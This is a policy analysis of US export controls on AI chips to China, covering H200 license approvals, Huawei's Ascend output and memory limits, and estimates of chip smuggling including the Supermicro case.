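The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, so those bound for China must first go to the United States for testing. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, explain that this route also lets the government collect its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the country. Some commentators regard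 the charge as an illegal fee for a license, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

The number of chips the 50 percent cap would allow depends on past US sales, which BIS does not publish. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimate the cap at just under a million H200s, which implies that US customers had bought about two million.

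### Approved, shipped and admitted

For most of 2026, outsiders had to infer the rule's effect from leaks and earnings calls. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export control law to publish the license records, which run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026 and cover both the H200 and the MI325X. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that 879,868 chips were approved, across 21 applications, out of 3,444,160 requested, or about a quarter. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the same figures in rounded form.

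The approvals below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), with subsidiaries grouped under their parent companies. The second-to-last row is the remainder.

| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
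| Other buyers | 307,868 |
| Total | 879,868 |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent. These four drew the most criticism because they are on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. The criticism is weaker for three of them because of the timing. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford, Bloomberg) reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, withdrew that list, and named them again in June, after the approvals. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025.

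Reports conflict on what Tencent requested. Eastland and Ford write that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it asked for. But J News Network reports that Nvidia applied in December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. Both accounts can be true only if Nvidia withdrew or reduced that application before BIS decided.

On paper, the approved chips would have added the equivalent of at least 880,000 H100s, since an H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and an MI325X does about a third more. That would be enough to run 220 copies of the illustrative pretraining run at once. Tencent's allowance alone would be enough for 37, which suggests that the buyers mainly wanted chips for experiments, RL and serving customers.

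BIS had marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped". According to AsiaOne, about ten Chinese companies had clearance for the H200 in May, but none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far.

Beijing was partly responsible for the delay. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already saying in January 2026 that China was rejecting the H200. Tang and Tran describe reports that regulators approved some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and warned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. By August China was issuing import licenses case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent were the first to receive deliveries.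 But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

Many of the H200s seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. US export rules treat the city as part of China, but it has its own customs border, so a chip can be legally exported to "China" under BIS rules without entering the mainland. Financial Express (2026), citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting there and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months.

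The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the others. AMD made at least 225,000 of the chips that BIS had approved by May, so the Hong Kong stock would equal nearly all of Nvidia's share, or more than all of it. Later approvals could explain some of that. The gap with Nvidia's revenue is harder to explain. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed sales of Hopper chips to China, about 2.2 percent of its data-center revenue. (Eastland and Ford attribute this to the H200, but Financial Express notes that the figure covers all licensed Hopper products.) At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, that would be 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold or the estimate is too high.

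The best guess is that some tens of thousands of the nearly 900,000 H200s approved had entered the mainland by November. That is still enough to matter for premise 1, because a company with 10,000 H200s has more than twice the 4,000 chips that the illustrative pretraining run needs, though it also has customers to serve.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Neither the January rule nor Congress had stopped these sales. Nvidia has not said why it stopped them, or for how long. The decision came days after Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive, in an episode that Eastland and Ford say raised doubts about whether Nvidia and the administration had done enough to respect the export rules. BIS had released its rule on remote access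 to chips abroad the day before Kress's announcement.

### Whether to sell at all

The official case for the sales is that they keep China's developers on American technology. Kessler said in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Huang had argued for months that shutting American chipmakers out would help their Chinese competitors. The reasoning is that a developer who can buy an H200 has less reason to rewrite its software for a Huawei chip, and that money spent on Nvidia's chips does not pay for Huawei's next design. Washington can also threaten to cut Chinese developers off later if they stay dependent, an option it would permanently lose if they switched.

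Brookings argues that a blockade makes sense if superintelligence is close and can only be reached with the best American chips, because a lead of a few years could then become permanent. Otherwise, it argues, tight controls cut US suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. Brookings favored looser controls in February 2026 because AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". That premise now looks doubtful, because DeepSeek's compact model has since made a large gain on a software engineering test from one version to the next. Better training methods could explain much of that gain, so it doesn't prove that more compute is still producing improvements, but it is evidence against a plateau.

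The dependence argument also works only if Chinese companies can buy the chips, and their own government has largely stopped them. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 policy does not appear to be changing China's push for a domestic AI industry. They expect imports to relieve shortages temporarily while Chinese factories scale up. If that is right, the United States gives up some of its lead and gains little lasting influence. Supporters could reply that Beijing would probably not ration the chips if Chinese companies didn't prefer them, and that companies that want more chips are at least still customers. I think the rationing is better evidence that Beijing will make real sacrifices to avoid dependence, in which case offering more chips won't create much of it.

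The case against the sales rests on how much compute they would add. Tang and Tran's figure of just under a million H200s is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. They also say the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could buy legally. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the gap in TPP between the best chip on sale in the United States and the best one available to China fell from 23.6-fold with the H20 to 3.54-fold with the H200. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold, so a Chinese buyer gets about twice as much TPP for the same money.

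The lag formula from the first section turns these numbers into time. Suppose Chinese factories make just under half a million comparable chips in a year and a million H200s arrive on top. The new supply then triples, and with compute doubling every six months the lag shrinks by:

6 months × log₂(3) ≈ 9.5 months

If only about 100,000 H200s arrive, supply grows by a fifth and the lag shrinks by about a month and a half. Both results are probably too high because they leave out Chinese developers' older, smuggled and rented chips, and the H200s would be a smaller share of a total that included them. The estimated reduction is a month and a half rather than nine months because China let in fewer chips than the United States was willing to sell.

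Critics in Congress worry more about who gets the chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the AI Overwatch Act, which would put the security conditions of the January rule into law. His committee approved it in January 2026. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of using export controls to bargain with China. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share of approvals that went to companies on the Pentagon's list "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had reviewed them seriously, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The department replied that the January rule adds significant security requirements, and Nvidia said that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

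Those conditions are hard to enforce once the chips reach China. Tang and Tran point out that a buyer can move chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work. US inspectors have little power there, and a US laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200 but not how it is used after export.

When chips are sold under license, BIS knows the buyer, the number of chips and the remote users that the exporter declared. It knows none of this about smuggled chips. For someone who hopes that governments will one day account for the world's AI chips and check how they are used, 10,000 licensed H200s are therefore less of a problem than 10,000 that nobody has counted. But this is a reason to grant a license only if a refused buyer would get the chips some other way.

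## China's own AI chips

If China turns away H200s, its companies need other chips. The main substitute is Ascend, a line of AI chips from Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company. Epoch AI cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. But the chips are weak by Nvidia's standards, and many contain foreign parts that Huawei can no longer buy legally.

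### From a design to a working cluster

Replacing Nvidia's chips requires several industries. Engineers design the processor. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, prints the design onto silicon wafers. A memory maker stacks memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires between them. Developers also need software to spread a model across thousands of chips and keep them busy. The controls severely restrict some of these steps and barely affect others.

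| What China needs | Main Chinese suppliers | What the controls do |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Huawei, Cambricon | Stop Chinese designers from having TSMC make their AI chips (foundry rule, January 2025) |
| Factory process | SMIC | Block the best lithography machines and many other tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, XMC | Block imports of the memory and of some tools for making it (December 2024) |
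| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Leave most tools available |
| Software | Huawei | Nothing directly |

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Since 2020 the United States has barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, on the grounds that TSMC's factories use American technology. In 2024 Huawei got around the ban by buying roughly $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. The wafers came from TSMC's 7-nanometer process. (The nanometers are a label for a generation of factory technology, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.)

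The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, uses two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and about 80 such dies fit on a wafer. If TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer, Huawei got 50,000 wafers and 4 million dies. If three quarters of those worked, Huawei had enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, each of which does about 0.8 times as much arithmetic as an H100 (0.8 H100-equivalents, or H100e). That would total about 1.2 million H100e, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The price and the share of working dies are assumptions, but even if the total were half as large, this one purchase through one intermediary would be comparable to most of a year's production.

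Analysts who took Huawei's Ascend chips apart found dies made by TSMC. According to the journal American Affairs, China's commerce ministry then put one teardown company, TechInsights, on its Unreliable Entities List, a blacklist, for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei's designs through a third party. It is now harder for outsiders to check what is inside Chinese chips, so every estimate below is less certain.

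BIS blacklisted Sophgo and issued the foundry rule in January 2025, after Huawei already had the dies. Before the rule, a foundry could take a customer's word about what a chip was for. Now it has to presume that any advanced processor die it makes is for a restricted AI chip. To overcome that presumption, the designer needs approved status, or the foundry or an approved packaging company has to certify that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The transistor limit is useful because a packager can check it without knowing who the real customer is.

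### Printing chips without the best machines

Without TSMC, Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in one pass. Their Dutch maker, ASML, does not ship them to China but still sells some older deep-ultraviolet machines there, as Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. In 2023, the Chinese toolmaker SMEE announced its own deep-ultraviolet machine for the much older 28-nanometer generation, but nobody has put it to use.

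SMIC prints its finest layers by exposing the same wafer several times with older machines, which is slow and expensive and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense through 2030.

Defects matter as much as density. If they fall evenly across a wafer, the yield, or share of dies that work, drops exponentially as the dies get bigger:

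yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an Epoch AI example, a phone chip of 137 square millimeters has an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimeter die, about the size of the H100's, would yield only 12 percent.

The formula helps explain why the Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, is slower than the 910C that came before it. Huawei cut the dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, a wafer would produce about 14 good dies of the old size and 50 of the new. Each 950 supplies about 0.5 H100e, but a wafer of the new dies supplies about twice as much compute as a wafer of the old ones. Heffernan cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that puts SMIC's 7-nanometer yield at 26 percent and TSMC's at 90 percent. Yield depends so much on die size that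 a single figure for a whole process is only a rough guide.

### The memory bottleneck

In 2026, memory is a bigger problem for Huawei than yield. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, predicted in 2025 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei the following year. HBM is the most expensive part of most AI chips. Epoch AI finds that HBM's share of component spending for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

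In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Most HBM comes from South Korea, so BIS used a foreign-direct-product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. The same package applied this approach to chipmaking machines from other countries but exempted allies with their own controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. The exemptions leave gaps. HBM makers need machines that etch vertical holes through each layer of a stack, and Epoch AI lists the American supplier, Lam Research, as restricted but not its Japanese rival, Tokyo Electron.

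Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months before the ban took effect. Epoch AI estimates what was left at the start of 2026 by working through Huawei's production:

1. It assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 of the older 910B, which needs four stacks, and 610,000 of the 910C, which needs eight.
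3. Assuming that one chip in five fails during packaging, these used about 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to account for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) smuggled into China in 2025. It assumed that any unusual rise in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, both of which allegedly sell to China, came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

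China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, its largest memory maker, which is about two generations behind the leaders. How much CXMT makes is in dispute. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT and the smaller XMC supply HBM for 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

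### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarize Epoch AI's September estimate that Huawei will produce under 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI made the estimate by adding up the chips that each source of memory can support. The last column below multiplies Epoch AI's unit counts by 0.5 H100e for each 950 and 0.8 for each 910C. The 950PR and 950DT are two versions of the 950 with different memory.

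| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, similar to a phone's, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is no more than 6 percent, even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. If Downing is right that the chips with Chinese HBM barely exist, the share falls from 3.8 to about 3.3 percent.

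Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 is that Huawei would make about 1 million H100e, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output, if all its HBM were Chinese. It starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will be putting 100,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and gives Huawei a falling share of them as other Chinese designers compete. Nvidia's lead is then its advantage in usable HBM multiplied by its advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM:

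2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks quickly, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so the overall gap only halves.

The 1 percent figure can mislead because it leaves out chips that don't use HBM. In 2026 the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's units, and its memory is probably Chinese too. Together with the chips that use Chinese HBM, it comes to about 500,000 H100e without foreign memory, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei seems likely to continue this line. Its September roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, includes a 960PR in 2027 with a quarter of the memory bandwidth of the 960DT.

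Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, a stage of inference that depends more on arithmetic than on memory. The chip may still be useful for training, because it has half the H100's memory bandwidth and half its arithmetic speed, which makes the ratio between them about the same.

H100e also measures only peak arithmetic performance. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running agents, Huawei's share in 2028 would be 3.2 percent. However, Ascend chips probably achieve a smaller fraction of their peak performance in practice than Nvidia's do.

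A small share of Nvidia's output is still a lot of compute. The illustrative pretraining run would take about 8,000 of the 950DT if they reached the same fraction of their peak performance as H100s. The 240,000 units with Chinese HBM are 30 times that number. A determined state would therefore have enough chips for a run of that size despite Huawei's shortage, which does more to limit how many experiments its companies can run and how many agents they can serve.

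### What satellites show at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Cottier and Bye (2026), also for Epoch AI, estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the site has roughly 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest by that measure.

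Analysts estimated how much electricity the computers draw by counting and measuring the cooling units in satellite images and working out how much heat they could remove. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, they then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation, to infer that the site held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The cooling method gives 286 megawatts for the four buildings with dense cooling, three of which are running. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the power estimate is probably about right.

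The chip estimate is less certain because satellite images can't show the chips. Epoch AI judges whether a building is running from signs such as the color smears that moving fan blades leave in the images, and scales the number of chips by the surrounding district's reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent. Even if every rack were full, Horinger would have only about 9 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

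Electricity does not limit the site, because China has power to spare. Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of the country's data-center capacity by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so Horinger uses 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2 for 7 percent of the compute. Horinger already has about 20 times the compute of the illustrative cluster.

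### Training models on Ascend

If China has enough chips for a training run, the most likely reason its developers still prefer Nvidia is software. Leading AI companies have used Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, for years, and Nvidia has fixed the problems they ran into. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Software can make a large difference even on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites measurements in which one program for running models produced nearly five times as many tokens per chip as another on the same Nvidia rack.

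In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried in 2025 to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers had concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, less than the 80 percent its arithmetic speed suggests.

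Chips that run at 60 percent would only slow training, and DeepSeek could have made up for that by using more of them. Adding chips would not fix a run that cannot finish. Training requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and a fault in one of them, or in the software that connects them, can stall the rest. Faults disrupt inference less because small groups of chips can work independently.

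DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips for inference at a data center in Inner Mongolia and has no current plan to train on them, according to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg. That number is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The site may partially open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

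Other companies report success. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim, which is arithmetically possible. If each chip were half as fast as an H100, the cluster could complete the illustrative pretraining run in 75 days at under 6 percent of its peak speed, as long as it kept working. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how good the model is or whether anyone could afford to train this way repeatedly.

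Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips with fast optical links, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Each CloudMatrix chip gets 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, about three times what a 910C would need under DeepSeek's calculation for V4-Pro. Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 chips, but they cannot all exchange data at full speed at once, so its performance depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips. *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (Global Times, 2026) reports Huawei's claims that it has deployed more than 1,000 of its large systems and that the next one can train models with up to 10 trillion parameters. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Huawei has not published the network measurements that outsiders would need to test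 the training claim.

### Whether the controls build a rival industry

Critics argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Jensen Huang called the shift to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had 66 percent of China's AI chip market in 2024 and that Bernstein analysts expect its share to fall to roughly 8 percent in the coming years. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. The newsletter Geopolitechs describes a future in which Chinese developers are locked into domestic software.

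This effort began before the October 2022 controls, however, as Huawei first released CANN in 2018. Besides rationing the H200, Beijing has told new data centers with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters reporting that Heffernan cites.

The ban on Nvidia's chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, but the limits on memory and lithography machines restrict how much Huawei can sell them. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China." As long as Huawei sells everything it makes, selling China more H200s would take few sales from it, and withholding them does little to raise its output this year. This weakens both the argument that the controls are building up Huawei and the argument that licensed sales will hold it back.

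Critics of the controls have a better case over several years. Revenue pays for new factories, and customers who have no alternative find the faults in CANN, Huawei's software. The controls don't stop Huawei from improving CANN, and China's AI companies may share more about their models with Huawei than closed American companies would with Nvidia. Huawei has also brought its 960DT chip forward by nine months.

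Packaging offers China another way to improve its chips. From 2030 Huawei plans to stack processor dies in its Ascend chips, so that two layers of older transistors do the work of one denser layer. China can import most of the machines for bonding two layers. Sales figures from Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, suggest that Chinese factories are buying them, since China's share of its revenue rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But stacking makes the yield problem worse. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks built from two phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those built from two 800-square-millimeter dies. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked processors in 2028.

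In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million Nvidia H100s a year, less than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. The estimate is rough because it assumes chips whose specifications Huawei has not published, but it suggests that Huawei's annual production would lag Nvidia's by more than four years.

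Other embargoed states gain less from Huawei than China does. Xu said the company supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is especially strong and has no plan for a full international launch. If Chinese factories become able to meet domestic demand, Huawei could sell to Russia or Iran without US approval, and the US would lose its influence over which states can buy AI chips.

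## Smuggled chips

Chinese companies that want more compute than Huawei can supply, or better chips than BIS will license, can turn to smugglers. Selling a US-restricted chip is legal inside China, so the trade is fairly open once chips cross the border. In early October 2026 Nvidia dismissed the diversion uncovered so far as insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026).

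### From a lawful sale to a Chinese buyer

Diversion usually starts with a legal sale. Nvidia sells chips to a company that builds them into servers, and the server maker sells the servers to a customer in a country where US rules allow it, who then resells them. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models two kinds of front, shell companies and cloud companies. Shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can buy far more chips directly from server makers or chipmakers and pass on some of them. Brokers connect these fronts with buyers in China, and each extra sale makes the chips harder to trace.

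Inspections miss much of this because a server can leave the day after an inspector visits. New servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before being installed, as Huang told the senators, so finding few machines running does not prove smuggling. A cloud company can also show visitors a real data center full of chips while it sends other chips elsewhere. Nvidia knows its own customers better than it knows the people they sell to. Huang blamed "our customers' customers' customer" for the leaks, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

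### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

That would be about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI equates nearly 300,000 H100e to a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which puts the legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million:

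660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35 percent

At the ends of the interval, the smuggled share would be about 20 percent and nearly 60 percent.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer, so Epoch AI estimates the total separately at each of these two points. To estimate how many chips were diverted, it collected twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or reporters had described, leaving out attempts known to have failed. One is a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. The twelve cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), account for about nine tenths of the total.

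Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

1. Some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips.
2. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so it cuts the total by about a fifth.
3. Investigators and reporters miss most smuggling, so it divides by the share they detect.

With the midpoint of each range, the first step leaves about 190,000 H100e and the second about 150,000. The result of the third depends on the detection rate:

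| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 190,000 |
| 25 percent | 600,000 |
| 10 percent | 1,500,000 |

This rough version comes close to Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion side, which has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost the whole range therefore comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at a median of about 25 percent. (Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, and a note gives 10 to 60.)

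Nobody can measure the detection rate, because that would require counting undetected shipments. Epoch AI based its estimate on the rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33 percent. It chose these over drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. A rate of 25 percent implies that for every chip in a known case, three others went unnoticed. That could be an overestimate, since most of the known volume is in two huge schemes, and schemes of that size are hard to hide. But investigators also keep open cases secret. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors made the Supermicro allegations public long after BIS put a hold on shipments to the company's suspect customer.

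For the resale side, Epoch AI follows CNAS and multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. In mid-2024 Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and New York Times reporters found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI's ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips:

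75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Epoch AI also assumes that about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass these vendors because the end users arrange the imports themselves, which raises the figure to about 145,000. Its simulation lets a few vendors sell far more than the others, which raises the total further. For 2025 it widens the range to between 20 and 200 vendors, because fewer reporters counted them. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States was blocking the H20 and the Financial Times reported over $1 billion of smuggled AI chips. The resulting resale estimate is 700,000 H100e over the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

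The final figure averages the two simulations, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two simulations are independent. They are not entirely independent, because five of the twelve cases appear in the evidence for both, and the Financial Times' $1 billion figure may include servers from the Supermicro scheme. The interval is therefore probably too narrow.

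Two earlier estimates came out lower. CNAS put the 2024 total at a median of 140,000 chips, and said the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares all three in H100e:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
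| Both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The intervals overlap heavily. The estimates differ more in H100e than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumes a newer mix of chips. For 2024 it assumes fewer A100s than CNAS did, and for 2025 it assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, for which BIS still presumptively denies export licenses to China. The three estimates agree partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI took its vendor ranges for 2024 from CNAS.

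Even the low end of the smuggling estimate is a serious problem for premise 2, that the United States can deny chips to the states it chooses. The illustrative pretraining run needs 4,000 H100s, and one broker in Epoch AI's list handled 4,800 chips. By the lag formula from the first section, smuggled chips that raise China's compute from 1.2 million to 1.86 million H100e would shorten its lag by about four months (6 × log₂ 1.55). The low and high ends of the estimate give about two and seven months. These figures assume that Chinese companies split smuggled compute between training and other uses as they do the rest of their compute.

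### Other evidence of smuggling

C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for smuggled chips in public records. In a six-month window up to January 2026, C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also found 50 export shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes individual purchases, including a server for facial recognition at Minzu University of China, which serves ethnic minorities.

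These sums are far smaller than Epoch AI's. The 50 shipments are worth about half a percent as much as the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. The records are good evidence that restricted chips reach state institutions through ordinary contracts, but they can't confirm that hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled.

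### Supermicro

Supermicro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected to it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

Prosecutors allege that the three worked with brokers who had customers in China. An unnamed Southeast Asian company ordered the servers. Supermicro assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan, and the buyer then sent them on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly used false documents to make the buyer look like the final user, and staged thousands of dummy servers for Supermicro's compliance team to inspect. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* reports that the Southeast Asian company bought about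 $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

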